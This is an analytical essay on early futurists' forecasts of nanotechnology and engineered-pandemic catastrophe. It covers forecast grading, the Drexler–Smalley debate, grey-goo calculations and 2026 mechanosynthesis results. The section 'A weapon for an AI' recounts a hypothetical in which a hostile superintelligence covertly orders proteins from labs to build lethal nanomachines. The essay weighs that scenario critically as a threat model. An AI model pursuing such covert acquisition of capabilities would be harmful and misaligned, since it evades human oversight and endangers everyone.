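The claims about mechanism and harm are conditional on the technology existing. Armstrong and Sotala treat conditional statements as a separate type when they sort predictions about AI. One of their examples is Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. The lack of mass unemployment in 2004 didn't prove Hanson wrong, because nobody had built the AI. Similarly, if assemblers are never built, the claim that they would kill everyone will go untested, whether the argument for it is good or bad.

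Splitting a warning into separate claims also shows how much confidence the whole warning deserves. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

### Checks that need no waiting

A set of probabilities can be checked for consistency before anyone knows what will happen. In the Oxford survey, the figure for all wars already includes nuclear war, so a rough check can leave out the nuclear answers. If the remaining dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995, or about 84%. That implies a 16% risk of extinction, compared with the participants' overall answer of 19%. Dangers missing from the list could account for the difference, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that several people wrote in others, such as a totalitarian world government or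 threats nobody could specify. The answers are therefore reasonably consistent, but they could still all be too high. Sandberg and Bostrom suspected this, and mention "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when a question divides it into parts.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so that good forecasters can be rewarded before the outcome is known. They hope that the easiest way to make these predictions is to reason carefully towards the answer that other careful people will reach. The method would have worked badly on the Extropians' mailing list, where anyone who knew that *Engines of Creation* was popular could have predicted the members' fears without knowing whether an assembler was possible.

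### How often are futurists right?

The early futurists left few forecasts that have come due, so the record of futurists in general is a useful base rate, meaning how often forecasts of a given kind have come true.

Kurzweil's record has had the most attention. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. According to his notes on the method, he recruited them on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them marked at least some statements, each in a different random order. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reported that 42% of their marks were true or weakly true and 46% were false or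 weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong found 34 volunteers to mark 105 statements, and about half of their marks were a flat "false". The volunteers all agreed that five statements were false, most of them about virtual reality. The statement with the best average mark was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

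Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether earlier futurists' record was bad enough to justify dismissing long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he chose them because they were famous for their fiction, whether or not their predictions had come true. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and, with help from contractors, marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Karnofsky's main results cover predictions at least 30 years ahead, and he counts those rated 4 or 5 as "difficult".

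| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two in the air. Karnofsky thought the three writers' record was mediocre but far from hopeless. He had some reason to be lenient, because he had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

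He also cites a 2002 study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Two other studies he mentions found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but he had read only their abstracts and could not say how hard the forecasts were.

Strict scoring gives far lower figures. One reviewer, who counted a prediction as correct only if every part had come true as written, passed 4 of 59 Kurzweil forecasts from a Wikipedia list. None of the other well-known futurists whose predictions were definite enough to score got above 10%. The same reviewer gave about 50% to a software engineer's predictions about his own industry, but had picked that engineer from memory as someone with a good record.

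Muehlhauser, who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence and found little. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes his search for gradings of large sets of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He then commissioned a new grading, and found its results difficult to learn from too. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues later scored avoid some of his complaints, because the experts gave probabilities for definite events. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. However, the samples were small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, whereas forecasts about assemblers had no past frequency to draw on.

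### Why the graders disagree

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to score because it can be compared with the true figure, which was about 370. Joy's date for intelligent robots is as hard to score as the weather forecast, because even if nobody has built one by 2031, his defenders can still say that it was possible.

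Scorers must also choose how many predictions a passage contains. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, but questioned why they counted as two predictions, since the second seemed trivial. Splitting a passage can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that is wrong, a hostile marker can count four errors where a friendly one counts one.

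Near misses also affect the scores. Counting all of Arb's ambiguous cases as wrong would lower Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. But Arb was not always generous. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong noticed that Arb had marked as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later.

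Armstrong's percentages raise a different problem because they are shares of all the marks his volunteers gave. A prediction that some volunteers marked true and others marked false therefore adds to both totals. Of the 105 statements about 2019, only three had an average mark that rounds to "true".

Language models have not removed the disagreement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. Arb found 14 predictions in it and the model found 15. Ten of Arb's predictions matched one of the model's, and seven of those ten received the same score. This overstates the agreement, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

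Even an undisputed score is hard to interpret unless you know how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser points out that getting half your predictions right is excellent if you gave each a 50% chance, but dreadful if you gave each 90%. He read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90–95% confidence, so he considered them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky concluded from the same 45% score that they could make interesting predictions but presented them too boldly.

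A reasonable starting estimate is that a bold, dated prediction about technology has a 30–45% chance of being marked correct under lenient scoring, and a much lower chance under strict scoring. This base rate applies mainly to whether a technology arrives on time. None of these studies used a sample of catastrophe warnings, so they give no comparable figure for how often a technology that arrives does the harm people feared.

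### Gradings from 2026

Recent forecasters have made their own work easier to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. By 2026 they had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil 42% for predictions ten years ahead, but the similar scores don't show that he is nearly as good a forecaster, because people who predict only one year ahead can attempt much more detailed claims, and the report's authors choose their own questions.

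*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, can be scored differently, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. Its authors did this in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They had expected the best score on a test of software repair to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. Overall, they judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

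Scoring the pace of progress is more informative than marking each date right or wrong, because it separates a forecaster whose dates are somewhat early from one who is wrong about the direction. The scorer still has to choose how to average the results, since averaging over categories gives 65% and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The paper favors the lower figure because 7 of its 15 individual predictions were about computing power. The method also requires intermediate progress that can be measured, which Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of grey goo did not provide.

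The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel at the start of 2018, and promised to score them for 32 years. Brooks (2026) is the eighth annual instalment, and in it he notes that his predicted dates start to become sparser around now. Few long-range forecasters have done this much. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone involved in the best-known forecasting exercises he looked at had ever checked the results.

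## What became of the fear of molecular nanotechnology?

By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler, and nobody had died from grey goo or in a nanowar. Forecasts of when the technology would arrive have been badly wrong. But a laboratory in Ottawa has begun to demonstrate the claim that scientists attacked most fiercely, that a machine could make chosen chemical bonds by pushing molecules into place.

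The fear rested on five claims:

1. Engineers can build assemblers.
2. Assemblers can copy themselves.
3. Since every copy makes more copies, a few machines soon become enough to threaten the planet.
4. A destructive replicator is easier to build than a defence against it.
5. Countries that have the technology, or nearly have it, will be tempted to strike first.

Grey goo requires machines that survive and replicate in the open, but a factory that quickly makes weapons and more factories would be enough for nanowar. Some of the best replies to the fear of grey goo therefore don't address the fear of nanowar.

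### Could an assembler work?

The most prominent sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He had become interested in nanotechnology in 1991 after reading *Engines of Creation*. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms at once around the site of a reaction, but its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. Atoms would also stick to the fingers that carried them and could not be released. The Foresight Institute, which supported Drexler, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers."

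Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduces the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that his designs had never included fingers. The atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded, so an assembler could position the whole molecule without gripping each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes, the natural machines inside cells, also work without fingers.

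Smalley used the comparison against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked in water could therefore make little beyond what biology already makes, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

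Drexler chose the dry approach, and now described a desktop factory without enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, as liquids and random motion do in a flask. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each arm to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose a different reaction.

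Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he said, they will usually react, but mostly not in the way you want.

By this point the two men disagreed about how many reactions work under mechanical control and how often. An experiment could settle that, but neither had one. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission of defeat, which it plainly wasn't, and Drexler relied on the calculations in *Nanosystems*. The US National Academy of Sciences examined those calculations in 2006 at Congress's request. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the Academy identified no specific technical flaw in them, but said that the speeds and error rates of the proposed machines "cannot be reliably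 predicted at this time."

Drexler had closed his open letter with a remark of Smalley's that has so far applied to both men. Smalley had said that a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and that one who says it is impossible is probably wrong.

### Copies of copies

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. A single machine that doubled at that rate would double 36 times in ten hours, producing about 68.7 billion machines. In *Engines of Creation* he had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days."

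Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first person to check this in detail. Soon after Joy's essay appeared in *Wired*, he published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" was his word for eating the ecosystem. He had a stake in the answer, and he thanked Merkle and Yudkowsky for comments, but he set out his assumptions so that anyone could change them.

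Freitas estimated that the smallest possible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that size, Drexler's 68.7 billion machines would weigh about a tenth of a milligram, so the danger lies in later doublings. Freitas assumed that the machines would consume living things, because plants and animals supply carbon and usable energy and rock contains little of either. Converting all the carbon in the biosphere would produce about 1.2 million billion kilograms of machines and take 109 doublings from the first one. That would take 30 hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling, or about three hours at 100 seconds. Freitas's own formula, in which each new part starts work before its machine is finished, gives slightly over two hours.

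He then considered what would slow the machines down. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the world from a single point, but an attacker could cut this to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. The designs of the time needed more sulphur than living things contain, which might slow copying by a factor of up to 41, though a better design might need less sulphur.

Heat was a more serious obstacle. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster as it warms. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

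t = E / (A × ε × σ × T⁴ − S)

where E is the waste heat from the last doubling, A the Earth's surface area, ε how readily the surface radiates (close to 1), σ a physical constant, T the surface temperature and S the heat arriving from the Sun. The replicators can finish sooner only if they make the planet hotter.

| Mean surface temperature | Warming above Freitas's baseline | Shortest time for the last doubling |
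|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 4°C | about 20 months |
| 27°C | 19°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | 39°C | about 6 weeks |
| 100°C | 92°C | about 12 days |

Freitas chose the first row for his headline because he thought warming of about 4°C was near the threshold at which climate monitoring would immediately detect it. Twenty months, he wrote, was "plenty of advance warning". Part of Drexler's warning still holds, because the last row shows that replicators could finish in a couple of weeks if they boiled the surface of the oceans. Freitas had shown that fast-spreading goo would be easy to notice.

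Even this depends on the machines wasting a lot of energy as heat. Drexler thought engineers could in theory cut the waste heat a thousandfold, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. With that reduction, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything.

Freitas also found a worse case than the one he started with. Replicators that floated in the air, took carbon from carbon dioxide and ran on sunlight could spread until they blotted out the Sun. Instruments monitoring the sky might not detect them until they blocked 1% of the light, and complete darkness would follow three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would find them sooner. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive machines from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. The machines would unfold a net around the whole Earth and clear the air of replicators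 in about 24 hours. His careful calculation included an estimate of how many replicators might be inside birds.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had "too often been about generalities", but said he had a number of concerns.

### Factories that cannot escape

Freitas thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be so hard to design that it was highly unlikely to appear by accident. Four years later, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, went further and argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody would need a free-living replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) told a general audience that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. A desktop factory that runs on special supplies could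 not spread through the wild.

This is a good reply to the fear of an accident. People who want cheap goods will build the factory, because grey goo is much harder to make and only someone who wanted it would try. Open Philanthropy reached the same view in 2015 and added that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could make such machines at all.

The reply does nothing about deliberate attack, because one factory can still make the parts for a second, which is why the title includes the word "exponential". In *Nanosystems*, Drexler listed among the possible abilities production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A government with one such factory in the morning could have hundreds by the following day, all making weapons. Drexler knew this, and complained in 2004 that talk of goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition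 between countries.

### Attack, defence and the temptation to strike first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had ranked nanotechnological attack so high partly because they thought defenders would lose. Freitas thought defenders had three advantages while the attacking machines were still multiplying. Defenders could stockpile machines in advance. Their machines could concentrate on fighting, while the attackers' also had to copy themselves and hide. Wrecking a complicated machine also takes less effort than building one. Once the attacking machines stopped copying themselves and began to destroy, only the stockpile would remain a full advantage.

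He illustrated this with an attack on one person. About five trillion machines, weighing some 40 grams in total, could kill a human being in one second, while a milligram of them would take about 60 years. A defence that catches the first milligram would therefore easily succeed, but Freitas's version requires around 100 billion monitoring machines in the body, checking every cell once a day. Protecting the rest of nature would take another thousand cubic metres of them, spread across the planet.

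So defence works once defensive nanotechnology is already everywhere. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about the years before that. Physics does not determine whether defenders would be ready first, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* concedes that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also records Joy's objection to the whole idea of a shield.

The claim about first strikes depended even less on physics. In July 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology would probably reach the economy gradually. Its first products might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram, with prices falling tenfold each year. But he expected the military effects to come early. He thought that merely automating the manufacture of plain diamond would give a country superior fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow not long after. Drexler accepted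 much the same premise but drew the opposite lesson, telling Smalley that failing to develop the technology would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament." If both were right, a country that developed the technology to protect itself would threaten its rivals. Nobody has refuted this argument, and nobody has tested it, because no country has the technology.

### The dates

In an essay he was still revising in 1999, Yudkowsky reported that Drexler was "now giving the ballpark figure of 2013" for molecular nanotechnology, and added that his own guess would be "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes the passage in a collection of his failed predictions, and says openly that it selects bad ones.

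Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly sound. Laboratories could make any DNA sequence to order and turn it into protein. Researchers could position single atoms with microscopes, and had recently used them to form chemical bonds. He inferred that the only thing missing was a small amount of knowledge, since 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology "overnight". He remembered a graph projecting that people would be able to manipulate objects as small as atoms in about 2035, but he set it aside because it was made before researchers had moved atoms with microscopes. In early 2001 he told the list that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected".

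| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | At least 16 years too early |
| 1999 | Drexler, as Yudkowsky reported him | About 2013 | At least 13 years too early |
| 2000s | Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration | Many molecular assembly lines working in parallel by 2023; nanofactories on sale by 2030 | First date missed; second very unlikely |
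| 2003 | Kurzweil | By the 2020s, molecular assembly helps to fight poverty, pollution and disease | No assembler, with three years left |
| 2014 | Moriarty | Small 3D objects built atom by atom, optimistically in about 30 years | Open |
| 2015 | Drexler and Phoenix | Possibly within a decade, given heavy investment and an agreed route | Condition never met |

Kurzweil made his prediction in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), where he also said that Smalley's denials would backfire. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist whose work involves moving atoms, made his in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014). He was describing slow, one-off construction of tiny particles, and thought a general-purpose factory was extremely unlikely before then. The 2015 forecast that Drexler and Phoenix gave to Open Philanthropy depended on investment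 that never came, so it was never tested.

Only the two forecasts from 1999 mattered to the rankings. Yudkowsky's belief that nanowar would come before AI depended on them. Both have already missed by more than a decade, and they will probably turn out to be wrong by several decades, because no laboratory is close to building an assembler.

### What the money bought

Governments spent heavily on what they called nanotechnology. According to The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers in Washington believed they were paying for Drexler's vision. The industry's aims were closer to products such as stain-free trousers. The official American definition covered the study and control of matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes much ordinary materials science.

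The public debate about danger moved in the same direction. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported that published research offered no sign that Drexler's machines were possible. The report dealt mainly with other kinds of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy found only two pages in it on ideas like Drexler's, based on the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. That is a thin basis for a dismissal, even if it described the literature fairly. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* observed that nearly everyone could agree only on the need to study whether tiny particles harm health and the environment. This was reasonable to study, but it concerned a different technology. People who heard in the mid-2000s that experts were looking into the risks of nanotechnology would mostly have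 been hearing about these particles.

A few people tried to build what Drexler had described. Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s and published a series of calculations about a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one simulation the tool pulled the atoms off again in 80% of attempts, but in a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time.

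The collaboration's only experimental team was Moriarty's. He had publicly criticized Drexler's ideas, and joined after arguing about them with Phoenix. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Hardly anyone had managed to image the necessary diamond surface atom by atom, so the researchers could not have seen whether a placement had worked. They turned to silicon and made an atomic switch they could flip mechanically. By the early 2010s the collaboration had faded away without placing a single carbon pair on diamond.

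Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that silicon looked more promising because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato complained that older, speculative papers still dominated much of the literature.

### Carbon on silicon

The next serious attempt used silicon. In late 2025 and 2026, the company CBN Nano Technologies published experiments in mechanosynthesis, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*.

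An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) brings a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons jump across the gap. The resulting current depends on the width of the gap, so the microscope can map the bumps made by individual atoms as the tip moves over the surface. The tip can also move atoms. But nobody knows exactly how the atoms at its point are arranged, and the arrangement can change during use, so the tip is a poor tool for repeatable chemistry.

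CBN reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. Its researchers scatter tall molecules of one design over a silicon sample, then build on the flat end of a second piece of silicon held above them. Each upright molecule serves as a tip that images the silicon above it and also carries the material for the next step. The molecule has three legs and a rigid cage containing a germanium atom. Two carbon atoms sit on top of the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. The apparatus operates at 4 kelvin, or −269°C.

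To place one pair of carbon atoms, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They start with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen, which makes it unreactive. Pulses of voltage knock off two hydrogen atoms and leave two reactive sites on either side of a shallow trough.
2. They move the molecule away from the building site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, exposing the carbon.
3. They line the molecule up beneath the middle of the two reactive sites and turn the voltage down to zero, so that only mechanical force can drive the reaction.
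4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after each approach.
5. At some point the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair settles across the trough.
6. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

By repeating the procedure, the researchers can place more pairs wherever they want, and they drew an X from nine pairs. They can also aim at an existing pair to lengthen it into a chain of four carbon atoms. The chains lasted for days and the pairs for up to weeks, which was as long as anyone watched them.

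Smalley predicted that the tool would stick to what it carried, but here it lets go more than nine times in ten. Calculations on small stand-in molecules don't explain why. They made the germanium–carbon bond marginally stronger than the silicon–carbon bond, yet the germanium–carbon bond is the one that usually breaks. The National Academy's caution about predicting such machines from calculations therefore looks wise. Smalley was also right that pushing molecules together is not enough to control a reaction. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen and the two prepared sites, the same kind of transfer gives a broad mixture of products, and Cowie and colleagues write that control depends as much on the site as on the tool. That is close to Drexler's answer in 2003 that engineers would change the conditions until the right reaction happened.

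*Mechanosynthesis*, which advocates of cryonics published as an overview of the series, adds two more reactions to the list. It reports that one tool removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, and that a redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at the milder temperature of −196°C. The publishers hope that such tools will one day repair frozen people, but they say clearly that none of this is an assembler. They conclude that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be design problems, not laws of nature. That seems correct for the reactions shown so far, which are still very few.

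### From eight atoms to a machine

The most complicated structure with published success rates is a pair of four-carbon chains side by side, made in four placements.

| Placement | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair, next to the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Third pair, lengthening one of them into a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Fourth pair, lengthening the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

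Each rate covers only attempts in which the earlier steps were done correctly. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of getting all eight atoms right is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. The 0.84 rate comes from only 32 attempts, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%, which would put the total between about 57% and 78%.

A 70 per cent success rate is impressive for placing eight atoms, but far too low for building a machine. Across all four steps, 24 of 351 attempts failed, or about one in 15. At that rate, a structure needing 100 placements would come out perfect less than once in a thousand tries. Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms. Placing them two at a time with an even chance of making no mistakes would require a failure rate of about one in 50 million, more than three million times lower than CBN's.

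This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a builder who can see mistakes can correct them. CBN's researchers image the site after every step, and in one experiment they removed a stray silicon atom. A working factory might also tolerate some defects. But removing a stray silicon atom is easier than removing carbon that has bonded in the wrong place. A machine that stops to take pictures also cannot make a million placements a second, and Drexler's 1,000-second copying time depended on speeds like that. Each molecule delivers its carbon once and then needs replacing, and nobody has shown how to reload it in place.

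The experiments partly support the first of the five claims by showing that mechanosynthesis is possible, at least for a few reactions on one surface near absolute zero. They provide no direct evidence that a machine could copy itself, let alone do so outdoors.

### Why did the forecasts fail?

One explanation is that the physics of molecular nanotechnology was wrong. If Smalley had been right in the strong sense, no amount of money would have produced a reliable placement, but CBN has now made hundreds. CBN's results can't rule out a weaker version, in which a few reactions work but too few to build an assembler.

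Drexler blamed politics, telling Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" of impossibility had held back American research. He had a point, since the collaboration that took him most seriously had only one experimental team working on diamond, for less than a year. CBN, by contrast, had money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, and its paper has 47 authors. With that funding, its laboratory did what the theorists had failed to get done in the 2000s. But the shortage of money was partly a result of the technical difficulties. Funders had little evidence to go on because nobody had done the experiments, which was partly due to the lack of funding.

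Lack of money also doesn't explain why the forecasts were so far off. Even with a large team, custom-made molecules and a new kind of microscope, the longest chain built so far has four carbon atoms. I think that more funding could have brought this first step forward by some years, perhaps ten, and that the remaining steps were always far harder than the forecasters of 1999 supposed. Yudkowsky had treated the missing knowledge as a small file that someone might stumble on. It has turned out to consist of thousands of practical details, such as which surfaces can be imaged and which bond breaks first, and people have had to discover them one at a time.

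### A weapon for an AI

While the original fear faded, Yudkowsky came to describe nanotechnology as something a hostile superintelligence might use. In his example, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Someone mixes the proteins, and they form a crude molecular factory. This builds a better one, and after a few rounds the AI has machines of diamond-like material that can kill everyone. In 2021 he began to call them "diamondoid bacteria". He offered the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better.

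This version of the argument doesn't depend on human engineers meeting a deadline, so the missed dates count against it much less. It still requires the chemistry to work.

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale reviewed the prospects for molecular nanotechnology. After corresponding with Moriarty and reading the Nanofactory Collaboration's papers, the physicist judged the field fairly dead and guessed that, at the current rate of research, the technology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. The physicist expected AI to speed up the calculations, but somebody would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed. An AI that tried to do all this in secret would probably be caught.

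According to this assessment, nobody had managed to place one carbon pair on a surface, but the 2026 results show that one laboratory now does so routinely. The results also support the physicist's suspicion that silicon would have been a better choice than diamond. The 60-year guess was based on the pace of research in 2023, so it now looks somewhat too long, but the failure-rate calculations give no reason to think that an assembler is near.

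Readers disagreed about what the investigation meant for AI. Some replied that the nanomachines were only an illustration, and that a superintelligence could use engineered germs instead. Others answered that people should become at least a little less confident in a conclusion when the most common example for it fails. The second group is right, though people whose worry never depended on diamond nanomachines should become only slightly less confident.

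Fewer people now treat nanotechnology as a leading danger in its own right. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", below the organisation's top priorities. This is partly because relatively little money is going into the technology, which makes the risk less urgent. Further investment on the scale of CBN's would weaken that reason well before anyone had an assembler.

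## What became of the fear of engineered pandemics?

Researchers could already alter viruses when the early futurists began to worry about engineered pandemics. Since then, COVID-19 has killed millions of people, and scientists and governments still disagree about whether it started in a laboratory. The futurists also feared that one person would make a plague on purpose. Nothing close to that has happened, and the deadliest bioterrorist attack on record killed five people.

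Early futurists reasoned that genetic tools were getting cheaper every year and scientists were publishing their methods, so more and more people would be able to make a dangerous germ, and eventually somebody would, out of malice or by mistake. Bostrom imagined a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" with a deadly virus that took a long time to cause symptoms. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe.

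In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), written with the Harvard psychologist, Rees recalls that the first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, while sequencing a person's genome now costs less than $1,000. But reading a genome is much easier than making a virus, so this price is a poor guide to how many people could make one.

Bostrom's main evidence was the Australian mousepox accident of 2001. The researchers soon published the result, which Bostrom took as a sign that nobody could contain such information, however dangerous. He also reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The mousepox virus does not infect people, though, and the result concerned how many infected mice died, while a pandemic also requires a virus that spreads well.

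### Why they ranked it below nanotechnology

Bostrom's descriptions of engineered germs and nanotechnological attack suggest why he ranked the germs fifth and the attack first, though he did not directly explain it. A germ needs a host, and some hosts usually survive, but the replicators he imagined could feed on any organic matter, poison the biosphere or block out sunlight. He also thought medicine based on nanotechnology might eventually end the worry about biological weapons, but he expected destructive replicators to arrive before any "active shield" that could stop them.

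Sandberg (2014) argues in *The five biggest threats to human existence* that some people usually resist a new disease, their children inherit the resistance, and evolution does not favour parasites that wipe out their hosts. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Exaggerating the risks* that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. These are good reasons to expect survivors of a natural plague, but weaker reasons to expect survivors of an engineered one, because its maker might not care whether the pathogen lasts.

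So the ranking made some sense for causes of extinction. For disasters that killed a million people, participants in the 2008 Oxford survey put engineered pandemics ahead of nanotechnological weapons. Bostrom, who organised the conference, also listed biological weapons and pandemic disease among the leading near-term to mid-term dangers in an interview for EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*. By 2014 Sandberg listed engineered pandemics second and nanotechnology fourth among five risks. He thought it was hard to make a machine replicate and that biology was "much better at it, by default".

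### Attacks, accidents and experiments

States and accidents have killed far more people with germs than terrorists have.

| Date | Event | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s–1940s | Japan's biological warfare programme | Deliberate, by a government | Up to 400,000 |
| 1977 | A flu strain from the 1950s returns almost unchanged | Probably a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial | About 700,000, by one estimate |
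| 1979 | Anthrax leaks from a Soviet weapons plant | Accident | At least 66 |
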